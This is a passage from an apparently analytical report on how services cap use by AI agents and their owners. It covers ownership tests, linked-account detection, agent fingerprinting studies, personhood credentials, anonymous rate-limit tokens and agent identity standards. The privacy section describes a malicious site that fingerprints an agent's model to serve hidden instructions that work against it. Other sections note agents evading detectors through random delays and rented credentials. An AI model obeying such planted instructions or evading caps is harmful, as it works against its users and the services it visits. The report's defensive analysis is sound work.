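Anthropic banned companies majority-owned by firms in regions it doesn't serve because such firms were reaching Claude through foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that the concern is control from those regions, and that the ban counts both direct and indirect ownership. An expert quoted in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called it the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company.

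The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* named Alibaba among the companies the ban could affect. If Anthropic's later accusations are right, operators affiliated with Alibaba still used Claude the following spring.

An ownership test also needs a method for adding up several owners' stakes. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published a rule that extended its restrictions on listed companies to businesses they owned. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* explains that it covered any business at least 50% owned by listed companies, separately or together. Three listed companies with 20% each would have brought a business under the rule. The rule was in force for about six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year in a trade deal with China, according to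 Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

Ownership is easier to document than control, but the two can differ. Suppose a Chinese company owns 30% of a Singapore firm and chooses its chief executive. The firm passes a 50% ownership test, even though the Chinese company may control it. Or suppose a Malaysian businessman owns and runs a relay that sends all of Claude's answers to a Chinese lab. The lab neither owns nor controls the relay, so only a test of who benefits would catch the relay. Benefit is harder to observe than ownership or control, because it depends on where the answers go after they leave Anthropic's servers.

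Several parties share control of an agent. The customer chooses the task, the operator can stop the agent, the developer shaped its behavior in training, and the cloud company can switch off its machine. The owner is usually whoever holds the account, often the operator, while the main beneficiary is the customer.

The best test therefore depends on the purpose of the cap. If a shop wants to share out scarce goods, it should count the customers who will receive them. If a website wants to prevent overload, it should also count operators, because an operator can slow the agents of hundreds of customers at once.

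### Who would prefer which unit

Operators would probably prefer websites to set a limit for each customer, because their total allowance would then grow with their business. *Towards an Agent-First Web* also ties the allowance to the user, by proposing that agents inherit a person's subscription. AI companies limit API access by organization or project, since these are the accounts they can bill and suspend. Developers have good reason to oppose a limit that makes all their customers compete for one allowance. The US government has chosen to count corporate groups and linked data centers in its chip rule because it wants to restrict computing power, not web traffic.

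A website's choice also depends on what it can require from others. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent, systems in which several organizations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company that runs all the agents can choose how to count them. A marketplace can admit only operators that label their customers.

On the open web, many agents may arrive without a label that a website can trust. The website could put them all under one shared limit, so that starting more of them would not raise the total allowed. But a large fleet could still use most of that limit, leaving very little for an honest person with one agent.

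## Detecting linked accounts

When agents have no labels that a website can trust, the site can still look for linked accounts, which are accounts that evidence suggests one party runs. A single fake account may have a believable name and profile, so *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* describes software that classifies a whole cluster of accounts at once. Examining accounts together matters even more for enforcing a cap, because each account in a cluster may have stayed within its limit.

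A detector typically works through these steps:

1. Collect signals about each account, such as when it acts, who its friends are and which internet address it uses.
2. Score how similar each pair of accounts is.
3. Draw a graph that connects every pair scoring above a set level.
4. Find clusters of connected accounts.
5. Decide how large or suspicious a cluster must be before the service acts.
6. Restrict the accounts, and let their owners appeal.

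The investigators who searched for airdrop farmers' wallets followed much the same steps, with payments as their main signal.

### Accounts that act together

SynchroTrap, which Facebook ran on its own site and on Instagram, looked for accounts that repeatedly did the same thing at about the same time. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) suggest that fake accounts do this for economic reasons. Their operators run many accounts from a limited number of machines, and customers who buy likes or followers want them by a deadline.

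SynchroTrap recorded each action as an account, a time and an object, such as a Facebook page or an internet address. Two actions matched if they involved the same object and took place within a set period, such as an hour. To measure two accounts' similarity, the software divided the number of matches by the number of different actions the accounts had taken between them. Suppose two accounts each upload ten photos from the same address in a week, and eight of the uploads match. Counting each match once, they have taken 10 + 10 − 8 = 12 different actions, so their similarity is 8/12, or 67%.

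SynchroTrap connected two accounts if the pair scored high enough. It grouped accounts that were connected, directly or through other accounts, into clusters, so two accounts in the same cluster could have little in common. It flagged clusters above a certain size.

In August 2013 SynchroTrap found more than 2 million accounts in 1,156 campaigns, or about 1,900 accounts per campaign. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and judged at least 99% of the sampled accounts malicious in each of the five kinds of activity that SynchroTrap covered. Facebook made large groups of the detected accounts solve CAPTCHAs and reversed their actions. The inspections could not show how many fake accounts SynchroTrap had missed.

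Cao and colleagues argued that SynchroTrap would restrain even an attacker with unlimited accounts. Their upper bound on the number of accounts that can act on one object undetected is the number of ways to choose half of the time windows in the detector's observation period. With four windows, the bound is six accounts. With a week of one-hour windows, the example settings in the paper, it is about 2 × 10^49, which is too high to restrain any attacker. The practical obstacle for attackers was that spreading the same work over more time or more machines made it less profitable.

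Timing is also less informative when many honest customers want the same thing. Thousands of unrelated fans may try to buy the same concert ticket in the same minute, and a price cut can send unrelated shopping agents to one seller at once.

### Friendships with real people

Other detectors examine an account's friendships. Anyone can create many fake accounts and link them as friends, but a friendship with a real person needs that person's consent. Researchers call a link between an honest account and a fake one an attack edge. When attack edges are few, a random walk, which moves from account to account along randomly chosen links, seldom crosses from the honest accounts to the fake ones.

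Suppose honest accounts have a million friendships with one another and only 100 with fake accounts, spread evenly. Each step of a random walk among the honest accounts has about a 0.005% chance of reaching a fake one, so a 20-step walk has about a 0.1% chance. With 100,000 friendships between honest and fake accounts, the chance for a 20-step walk rises to about 62%.

SybilGuard and SybilLimit, from 2006 and 2008, used such walks to decide whether to accept a newcomer. SybilGuard follows one long walk from each of two accounts and checks whether the walks meet. SybilLimit uses several shorter walks and compares only the last link of each, as *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) explains. Walks from two honest accounts will probably meet, while a walk from a fake account mostly stays among other fakes. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) notes that SybilGuard's reasoning holds only when there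 are few attack edges.

Each attack edge still lets some fakes in. With k honest accounts, the bound per attack edge is on the order of √k × log k fakes for SybilGuard and log k for SybilLimit, according to the summary in *Follow Spam Detection based on Cascaded Social Information* (2016). For a million honest accounts, ignoring constant factors, the bounds are about 14,000 and 14 fakes per attack edge. Someone who persuaded 100 real people to accept a friend request could get about 1.4 million fakes past SybilGuard, but only about 1,400 past SybilLimit. SybilLimit's guarantee holds only if the number of attack edges stays well below k/log k, which is about 72,000 in this example.

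SybilRank ranks accounts instead of accepting or rejecting them. It starts short walks from accounts known to be genuine and ranks the accounts they seldom reach as most suspicious. *Aiding the detection of fake accounts in large scale social online services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) reports a test at Tuenti, a Spanish social network. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts ranked most likely to be fake deserved suspension. When Tuenti relied on user reports, only about 5% of the accounts its staff inspected were fake.

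The assumption behind these methods failed on Renren, a Chinese social network with 220 million users. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) examined about 660,000 fake accounts and found that more than 70% had no links to any other fake. The fakes sent requests to popular members, who were more willing to accept strangers. In a smaller sample, people accepted 26% of requests from fake accounts and 79% of those from honest ones. With so many attack edges and so few links among the fakes, the fakes did not form a separate region that a random walk could avoid. Some of the accounts could still be linked because they promoted the same spam blogs at similar times.

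Later systems tried to allow for careless users. Íntegro predicts which real people are likely to befriend fakes and gives their friendships less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Íntegro's precision at Tuenti, the share of flagged accounts that were fake, was up to ten times SybilRank's. Precision can't exceed 100%, so SybilRank's must have been about 10% or less in part of that comparison, far below the 90% in the earlier test. Precision on one sample of accounts may therefore be a poor predictor of precision on another. Facebook's SybilEdge used people's responses to a new account's friend requests, and *Friend or Faux* (2020) reports that it worked well after only a few requests.

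Friendship links are little help in judging most accounts under a cap, because ticket buyers and API customers usually have no friends on the service. Even on a social network for agents, a link may mean very little. Li found that 86% of first contacts between Moltbook agents came from one agent commenting on a new post in its feed, and that only about 1% of comment links ran in both directions. A fake account on such a site could collect links from honest agents just by posting.

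### Addresses, browsers and payment cards

Running many accounts takes machines, internet connections and ways to pay, so accounts that share them may have the same owner. An internet address is easy to check but often has many users. In 2013, a few addresses each had more than 100,000 Facebook users a day.

A browser fingerprint combines traits that a website can read, such as the browser version, screen size, time zone and installed fonts. It can link visits from one device even if the IP address changes, but similar devices may have identical fingerprints. In a 2026 experiment in which 56 students used their own computers, the most common fingerprint accounted for 12.5% of the human data.

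A shared payment card is usually stronger evidence because people seldom pay for a stranger's account, though relatives and colleagues also share cards. Ticketmaster recognized some brokers partly by their card numbers, and Anthropic used shared payment methods to help connect accounts that it attributes to DeepSeek.

### What agent fingerprints identify

That experiment was part of a wider effort in 2026 to fingerprint AI agents that browse the web. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared the students with seven agent products as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a test website. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each point they clicked, while the students moved theirs across the page. Several agents pasted text or left only a few milliseconds between keystrokes.

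Behavior also distinguished the products from one another. A classifier that used only behavior scored 0.999 on F1, a measure out of 1 that penalizes both missed cases and wrong identifications. It scored only 0.63 to 0.80 on a task missing from its training data, but adding browser fingerprints raised those scores to at least 0.93. Cloudflare's free bot controls fully blocked only one of the seven products, Manus, which was already in the company's directory of known bots.

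Much of the fingerprint comes from the harness, the software through which a model operates a browser. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, could tell apart three harnesses running the same OpenAI model. The agents from Anthropic and Google made almost identical network connections but used the mouse and keyboard differently.

An agent's behavior can also reveal which model runs it. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in one harness and tried to recognize each from its clicks, scrolls and pauses. Average F1 across four sets of tasks was 0.75, about ten times the score from guessing. But when they changed the harness, a classifier trained on the old one did little better than chance. Training on both harnesses brought F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81.

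All three studies identify a product or a model, not the person using it. If 500 visitors are Manus agents, a website still has to find out whether they work for 500 customers or one. Knowing that a visitor is an agent also doesn't help much once many honest customers use agents.

### Unrelated agents that look linked

A shop could easily mistake different people using the same AI agent for one customer. Manus runs in the cloud, and 96.56% of its runs in Wang and colleagues' tests had the same browser fingerprint. If its runs for unrelated people were equally uniform, about 966 of every 1,000 would have the same fingerprint.

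Agents that run on a customer's computer mostly have that computer's traits, so their users should be easier to tell apart. But three competing products had the same fingerprint on the researchers' Mac. Skyvern, an open-source agent, replaced some of the real traits with its own. It reported the same screen size and New York time zone on both Mac and Linux.

Timing can create false links too. Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes them at regular intervals of four hours or more. Agents belonging to two strangers may keep appearing together if they happen to start at the same time and run on the same schedule. Near-simultaneous comments are also common on Moltbook. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that 90.3% of posts received their first reply within a minute. The short gaps between the four prolific accounts in Li's study are therefore evidence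 of a link mainly because they recurred on hundreds of posts.

Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 3,734 Moltbook agents, 13.7% of the total. These agents had similar names, were active at the same times or posted the same text. In the largest operation, 136 differently named agents posted identical instructions for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times. One operator probably controlled them all, though separate owners could have used the same script. Copied text is weaker evidence on Moltbook than elsewhere, since another analysis that Li cites found that about a third of all messages duplicated viral templates.

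Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, built a graph of coordination on the same site. Whenever at least a minimum number of agents acted on one post or comment within a few minutes, they linked every pair of those agents. They warn that coordination is not necessarily malicious and that nobody has confirmed their labels. They add that a detector can look better than it is if its training and test data come from the same weeks and communities, because the data change over time.

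Agents with different owners may coordinate without anyone telling them to. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that autonomous agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real information campaigns without direct human control. Because such agents have different owners, a shop that limits purchases per person would be wrong to treat them as one customer. A website that wants to damp a cascade may still have good reason to slow them as a group.

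### One owner's agents that look unrelated

Repeated text used to expose many spam campaigns, but language models have made it much less useful for detection. *TeleTwin* (2026) describes earlier campaigns in which many accounts pushed the same content at the same time, and says language models now make such surface signals easy to avoid. It also cites a study in which bot detectors trained on older data were less accurate against a simulated network of accounts run by language models. Text alone would not have linked Li's four Moltbook accounts.

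Agents can vary their behavior as well as their writing, but a detector can adapt. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between actions, their classifier became much less accurate. After retraining on delayed sessions, it recovered most of its accuracy and relied more on what the agents did, including where they clicked. Telling every model to follow the same browsing procedure reduced the classifier's F1 on one shopping task from 0.917 to 0.443, and retraining raised it to 0.955.

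The researchers could easily retrain the classifier because they had run the agents themselves and knew which model produced each session. A website trying to link accounts has no such labels to learn from, and it also encounters agents it has never seen. The classifier was usually better than chance at recognizing that a session came from an unfamiliar model, but it was not reliable.

These experiments don't directly measure how well one owner's agents could pass for agents with different owners. A better test would have many people use the same product, some with one account and some with fifty, and check whether a detector could group the accounts by owner. Until somebody publishes such a test, a high score for recognizing agents is weak evidence that a service can enforce a cap on their owners.

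### Why accurate detectors flag honest people

Even an accurate detector can flag many honest accounts, because honest accounts far outnumber fake ones. Suppose a service has 1 million accounts, of which 2% are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts will flag 18,000 of the 20,000 fakes and 9,800 of the 980,000 honest accounts. About 35% of the flagged accounts will be honest.

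The table varies the share of fakes and the error rate. In every row the detector catches 90% of the fakes.

| Accounts that are fake | Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Fakes flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Innocent share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 5% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 85% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1,800 | 998 | 36% |

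To keep honest accounts below 1% of those flagged when 2% of all accounts are fake, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 5,400. Small tests can't establish an error rate that low. On Renren, a limit of 40 friend requests an hour would have caught about 70% of a sample of 1,000 fakes and none of 1,000 honest users. But if the true error rate were 0.3%, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen honest users would show no errors about 5% of the time. Across 220 million users, that rate would wrongly flag 660,000 people.

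Comparing pairs makes the problem worse. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a million would create about 500,000 false links. Under SynchroTrap's clustering rule, a single false link could place an honest account in a large cluster of fakes.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first's. In the original example, suppose the service accepts a flag only when a second test agrees, and that test flags 80% of the fakes the first one caught but only 5% of the honest accounts it wrongly flagged. That leaves 14,400 fakes and 490 honest accounts, so about 3% of the flagged accounts are honest. But errors are often not independent. A family may share an internet address, a computer and a payment card, and so fail checks on all three for the same reason.

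The right response depends on how often the detector is wrong. A service could make flagged accounts share one allowance, much as the Arbitrum Foundation described merging linked wallets, rather than ban them. Requiring a CAPTCHA is even milder, but many agents can now solve one. Appeals can correct some mistakes, but if the owners of all 27,800 flagged accounts appealed and each review took ten minutes, staff would need about 4,600 hours. Agents could also easily write plausible appeals for the fake accounts.

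### Who is wrongly flagged

The clearest evidence of harm is for people who share an internet address without choosing to. The older address system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and many internet providers have hundreds or thousands of customers share each one. North American and European organizations received the largest blocks decades ago, so sharing is most common in places that came online later, including much of Africa and parts of Asia.

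In October 2025, Giotsas and Fayed's *One IP address, many users* described how Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, identifies these shared addresses. The websites limited requests from shared addresses three times as often as requests from unshared ones, even though shared addresses had a lower average rate of bot traffic (7% compared with 13.1%). The median rates were nearly equal, so the gap in the averages came mainly from unshared addresses with a great deal of bot traffic. Giotsas and Fayed think websites were probably reacting to the number of people behind each address.

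A cap on each address leaves each customer with a smaller share as more customers use the same address. If a website allows 100 requests a minute per address and 1,000 people share one, each gets an average of one request every ten minutes, while someone with their own address gets 100 a minute.

Households face a similar problem on a smaller scale, though there is less published evidence about them. Two adults who each want four tickets may look like one person with two accounts. Behavioral detectors could also misclassify people whose habits are missing from the training data. Wang and colleagues studied only undergraduates, and someone who uses voice control or a screen reader might seem automated by comparison.

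Some accounts that share an owner are harmless. Yang and colleagues excluded several such cases from their definition of a Sybil, including people who use a pseudonym for privacy, keep work separate from personal life, or run an account for a young child. A service that forbids second accounts would penalize these people, but one that only caps their total use could let them keep both accounts.

### The privacy cost

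A service can link accounts only by collecting information about everyone, including honest users. A study by Crichton and colleagues, which Kang and colleagues cite, examined the browsing behavior of more than 150,000 people over two years. Users lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a new session. Their habits changed slowly over months, so clearing cookies or opening a new account would not have made them anonymous again. A ticket seller could use such data to find a broker's accounts, but a website could also use it to identify someone who uses a pseudonym to discuss an illness or criticize an employer.

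Fingerprinting also creates risks for people who use agents. Lugoloobi and colleagues collected their data with a small script that any website could run without the agent detecting it. A malicious site that recognized the model could choose hidden instructions known to work against it, or serve confusing pages that made an expensive model use more computation at its user's expense. Other visitors would see a normal page, so the attack would be hard to discover.

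## Credentials that tie agents to a person or firm

To link accounts by their behavior, a service has to watch everyone. A service that uses credentials instead asks customers to prove something about themselves when they request an allowance. A credential can help enforce a cap by proving that an account holder is a person who doesn't already have an account. It can also tie each agent to a principal so that all of that principal's agents share one allowance.

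A shop that limits each customer to four toys needs to check that each registered principal is a different person and to count purchases by principal. If it checks identity but counts purchases by agent, one customer can buy 100 toys through 25 agents. If it counts by principal but doesn't check identity, the same customer can register as 25 principals with one agent each.

### One credential per person

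*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) describes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. An issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one. The holder uses a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

The issuer checks people when they enroll, perhaps against a passport or tax number, and checks again from time to time. A forum could then allow one account per credential. Anyone who tried to open a second account would have the same pseudonym, so the forum could refuse without learning the person's name.

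The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. A credential holder can still open an account and hand it to an agent, so the credential does not prove that a person is typing, and a service that wants to ban agents still has to detect them.

World ID, the best-known system of this kind, is run by World, the iris-scanning project formerly called Worldcoin. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) gives World's own count of about 18 million verified people, roughly 0.2% of the world's population, so a shop that accepted only World ID would turn away nearly everyone. *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (Axios, 2026) reports that World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. World has since sought business customers, and *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*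 (Singal, 2026) describes tools it launched for banks in October.

### Counting uses without names

A pseudonym is enough to enforce a limit of one account. But if a service counts 100 requests a day under one pseudonym, it can also see everything that person does there. Cryptographers have a way around this. In 2006 Jan Camenisch and colleagues published a scheme that lets people use a service a fixed number of times per period without the service being able to connect the uses. In simplified form, it works like this:

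1. The user's device picks a secret number s. The issuer checks the person and signs the secret without seeing it. It signs only one secret per person.
2. For each use, the device computes a tag, F(s, service, period, i), where i is a whole number from 1 to K. The function F always gives the same output for the same inputs, but its outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know s.
3. The device sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Here the statement is that the tag comes from a signed secret, this service, this period and an i between 1 and K.
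4. The service checks the proof and looks for the tag among those it has already accepted. It refuses a repeat. Otherwise it stores the tag and grants the request.

If K is 3, Ann's device can make exactly three tags for one website today. For a fourth request it would have to repeat a tag or use i = 4, for which no valid proof exists. The website can't tell whether the three tags came from Ann or from three people. Tomorrow she can make three new ones. In the 2006 scheme, anyone who uses a tag twice also exposes their identity.

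This method can also apply one cap to all of a person's agents. If Ann gives her secret to 25 agents, they share only three tags, and the website doesn't need to know that the agents belong to the same person. The agents have to coordinate, because if two use i = 1, the website will refuse one. An agent that leaked the secret would also give away Ann's allowance at every other service, so it would be safer for her phone to keep the secret and hand out finished tags.

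Privacy Pass, an internet standard that Cloudflare and Apple use, is a simpler alternative. An issuer signs a batch of random tokens without seeing them, and the user spends them one at a time. Current issuers verify that the user has solved a puzzle or has a genuine device, but they don't verify that each user is a unique person. According to Porcelli, the draft of a variant designed to rate-limit each user has expired.

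Porcelli proposes combining Privacy Pass with the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by December 2026. A person's wallet would prove to an issuer that it holds a state identity record, and the issuer would sign k tokens per period. Each token would open one session at a website, which could also limit how fast a visitor loads pages and how long the session lasts. If k is five and the website allows ten pages a minute in one-hour sessions, a person and all their agents could together load at most 5 × 10 × 60 = 3,000 pages from that website per period.

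The wallets can't yet enforce this limit. The issuer would count tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, but the current wallet design lets people hold several pseudonyms with one issuer and delete old ones. Someone who created 20 pseudonyms would get 100 tokens instead of five. The EU's technical framework calls for pseudonyms that people can't multiply this way, but no released wallet has them.

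### Naming the agent or naming its owner

Other proposals start with the agent. Alan Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that each running instance of an AI system should have an ID, with information attached for anyone who deals with that instance. This would help someone investigating an accident, but a person who starts 25 agents would have 25 valid IDs. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) lists swarms of individually valid agent identities as a threat and assumes that attackers can register identities and copy models at negligible cost.

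To count agents from the same person or firm together, a service must identify whom each agent acts for. Tobin South and colleagues proposed authenticated delegation in 2025. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "sign in with" buttons, so a person can authorize an agent and limit what it can do. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, describes similar credentials that name both the agent and its owner.

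*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ties an agent to its owner and also verifies the agent's code. A user passes an identity check and creates an entry on a blockchain, then registers each agent under that entry. The agent checks its operator's biometrics before it will run, and produces a cryptographic proof that it is running the registered program. A website could use the public entries to find all of one owner's agents and give them a single allowance, provided the identity check stopped people from creating more than one owner entry. However, anyone else could use the same entries to list a person's agents.

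Tying an agent to a person or firm is harder when agents start other agents. *AgentID Protocol* (2026), a draft standard, gives the example of an agent that starts a second, which starts a third. A service that receives a request from the third can't see who originally authorized it. The draft would make every agent identity traceable to a verified person or organization. It also lists rate-limit evasion as a problem, because services that can't identify agents fall back on IP addresses, which agents "trivially rotate".

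### A shared allowance in use

The search company Exa already gives all of a person's agents one shared allowance of free requests. Exa's *World AgentKit* describes the system, which uses a toolkit from World. The owner verifies with World ID and registers each agent's cryptocurrency wallet in a public registry called AgentBook. When an agent asks for a free search, Exa has it sign a challenge with its wallet. Exa then looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous number for the owner, and checks how many free requests that owner has left.

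Each person gets 100 free search requests a month on Exa and another 100 for retrieving page contents. Someone with 25 agents therefore gets 200 free requests in total, not 5,000. After that, the agents can pay for each request, so the cap limits free use but not the total load on Exa's servers.

AgentBook seems to offer less privacy than personhood credentials promise. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* says World ID now creates a one-time code for each verification so that services cannot match their users. But if AgentBook returns the same owner number to every service, as Exa's account implies, two services could compare numbers to find one person's agents. They would not learn the person's name unless one of them already knew it.

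Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, uses the same toolkit, but to reserve its "Verified" browsers for agents with a human behind them. This requires proof that a person exists, but not a running total of what that person's agents have done.

### What the standards count

Most current standards help a service recognize an agent or its owner, but leave the adding up to the service.

| Design | What a service can check | Do one principal's agents share an allowance? |
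|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | which operator signed the request | only if the principal is the operator |
| Authenticated delegation | who authorized the agent | if the service adds up their requests |
| Lin and colleagues' agent IDs | the owner's entry and the agent's code | if the service adds up their requests |
| AgentKit at Exa | an anonymous number for the owner | yes, for free requests |
| Porcelli's tokens | that a trusted issuer signed the token | yes, once wallets limit pseudonyms |

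Under Web Bot Auth, automated programs sign their web requests, and websites check the signatures against a key that the programs' operator publishes. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has adopted a first draft. The draft does not cover end users, so a website could use it to limit an operator but not to divide the operator's allowance among customers.

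Payment companies have mostly worked on making agents safe to shop with. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets a shop recognize an approved agent by its signature. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the customer sign a mandate specifying what the agent may buy. A spending limit in a mandate protects the customer from the agent, but it doesn't enforce the shop's limit of four toys. The customer could sign 25 mandates, so the shop would still have to add up that customer's orders.

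Many of the newer designs are unfinished. Of the 13 Ethereum standards that deal directly with AI agents, only two were final when *Toward Web 4.0* surveyed them. In March 2026 the identity company Vouched donated another framework, now called KYA-OS, to an industry group. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* describes it as a standard for identity and delegation.

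### Rented and sold credentials

A credential can prove that a unique person enrolled, but not that the same person is using it now. The cryptocurrency network Idena had members worldwide solve puzzles at the same moment, so that nobody could easily pass the test for two accounts. According to Porcelli, people then rented their keys to "puppeteers". In another documented case, a black market sold Worldcoin-verified identities for under $30.

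At $30, an identity costs about 115 times as much as an average American phone verification, but the hypothetical reseller would still make $370 on each. Almost 25,000 accounts, the number Anthropic says Alibaba's affiliates used in the spring, would cost about $750,000 instead of $6,500. A large AI lab could afford that, but it would also need to find 25,000 willing people, and its demand would probably push up the price.

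A personhood credential is also worth more to a buyer than an account at one service, because it works at every service that accepts it. If 100 services each gave new users something worth 50 cents, a buyer who paid $30 for a credential could collect $50 worth of benefits. The credential is designed so that no service can tell it is also in use at the others.

Adler and colleagues warn that "authentication farms" would emerge if one credential could verify any number of accounts at a service, with people verifying accounts and passing them to AI systems. Their main remedies are to limit how many accounts a credential can verify at each service and to check regularly that the original holder still has the credential. These checks work well against theft, but someone who sold a credential can come back and pass the check for the buyer. A buyer with thousands of credentials would have to arrange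 this with thousands of people.

Porcelli answers that people who rent out tokens can sell only their own share. If each person can appear just once on a website, the person renting out a token and the buyer can't both use the site that day. A fan who wants concert tickets would therefore lose something by renting out a token, but someone who never goes to concerts would not. Lin and colleagues' biometric check has a similar gap, since owners could unlock their agents and then take instructions from whoever is paying.

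World ID's newer accounts could expand or shrink the market. According to Mobile ID World, owners can use them on several devices and recover them if they lose access. Multi-device use may make an account easier to share, but recovery may make it riskier to buy, because the seller could take it back.

*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that the guarantees of World ID and of rate-limited Privacy Pass hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share credentials and automated agents can't generate them. Even if people rent out their credentials, a buyer can't get more than there are people to enroll, whereas the supply of wallets or email addresses has no such limit.

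### Several issuers and mistaken ones

People can also get more than one credential honestly. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single government or company controls who counts as a person. They accept that each person could then hold a few credentials. If a website accepts m issuers and each gives a person k tokens, that person has m × k tokens. A ticket shop that meant to sell four tickets per person but accepted five issuers would let someone with a credential from each buy 20.

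The shop could lower its limit to one ticket per credential, but then someone with a single credential could buy only one. It could accept just one issuer, which would exclude everyone who can't or won't enroll there. Or the issuers could compare their records to find people who enrolled twice, which would create the central database the designers want to avoid. Adler and colleagues think a small, known number of credentials per person is the best compromise. This works against a campaign with 10,000 fake accounts, but less well for rationing scarce tickets.

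Issuers also make mistakes. Adler and colleagues note that guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, suggested asking applicants on a video call to move their heads to show the video was live. AI can now imitate such movements with a lifelike avatar. If an issuer with 10 million members wrongly gave second credentials to 0.1% of them, it would create 10,000 extra identities.

A dishonest issuer could create any number of false tokens. Because the tokens are anonymous, a website could not tell which were false and would have to reject all of that issuer's tokens, including those of honest members. In Porcelli's design, the damage ends when the issuer's key is removed from the list of trusted issuers, which requires someone to run the list and someone to notice the fraud.

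### Firms and their subsidiaries

A system that counts people doesn't suit companies. If a company's agents used its employees' credentials, a company with 1,000 employees would have 1,000 allowances, and an employee who left would take one with them. Ticket brokers who hired buyers worked in much the same way.

If each company had its own credential, a firm with ten subsidiaries would get ten allowances, all under true names. To prevent this, the credential would have to name the ultimate parent, and the issuer would need a reliable record of who that is. The United States has just exempted its own companies from the federal ownership register that might have provided one.

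*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes having AI agents act through a new type of legal entity, the "A-corp", with a public registry where others can trace its ownership. A bank or shop could check an agent's signature against the registry in an estimated 100 to 300 milliseconds. The registry would help identify openly related companies. But the check only confirms what is recorded there, so an owner who hides behind a nominee could still register several A-corps that seem unrelated.

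### People without documents

Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that around 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. If websites required a credential based on such documents, these people would lose access or be limited to a smaller allowance for anonymous users. Refugees may have particular trouble getting or keeping a credential.

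Adler and colleagues reply that a credential need not depend on government papers. Other issuers could use biometrics or social connections, and might reach some people who have no digital identity today. They also suggest using credentials for optional extras instead of basic access. For a cap, that could mean giving everyone a modest allowance and verified people a larger one. The basic allowance would have to be small enough, or hard enough to obtain, that someone running many Sybils would gain little from collecting it.

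People who lose their phones need a way to recover their credentials. If recovery is too easy, somebody could report a credential lost, get a replacement and use both. An issuer can cancel the old credential only if it keeps enough information to find it, which conflicts with the aim of storing as little as possible.

### Surveillance and control

A government that issues credentials can also withhold them. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile government could use this power to silence dissidents, and that people may speak less freely if they merely fear they can be traced. In Porcelli's design, the state can't see which websites a person visits, but it can learn who has enrolled and stop a person from getting new tokens. Tokens the person already holds keep working until the period ends.

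The anonymity is also limited. A website still sees a visitor's internet address and browser, so it may recognize someone even if their credential reveals nothing. A website could trick people into uploading their identity documents by pretending that their credential needs renewing. And if someone collects tokens just before visiting a website, the issuer and the website could work together to narrow down who the visitor is by comparing times.

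Some governments have restricted Worldcoin's collection of biometric data, claiming it broke local law, but later lifted some of the restrictions. An iris scan is an especially sensitive basis for a credential because people can't change their irises after a leak.

The designers' strongest reply is that the likely alternative is worse. Adler and colleagues expect that, without anonymous credentials, institutions under pressure from AI-driven fraud will demand full identification. Age checks in the United States lend this some support. In the states that require them, according to research cited by Porcelli, one company serves more than 60% of the websites that verify age. The company often asks visitors for a face photo, a government ID and the name of the site they want to visit.

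This comparison favors credentials only where a website would otherwise require identification. Many websites require nothing from visitors today, so even an anonymous credential would be a new requirement. A site with little to gain from counting people could limit its total load instead.

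## Making each identity cost something

A website that doesn't check who its customers are can still ask for proof of cost, which is evidence that a customer has spent or risked something scarce for each identity. Newcomers might have to solve a computational puzzle, pay a fee, leave a refundable deposit, or accept a small allowance until they earn a larger one.

The table shows what each of these might cost an operation with 24,000 identities, roughly the number of fraudulent accounts in the first distillation campaigns Anthropic reported. The prices are only examples, and the interest rate is 5% a year.

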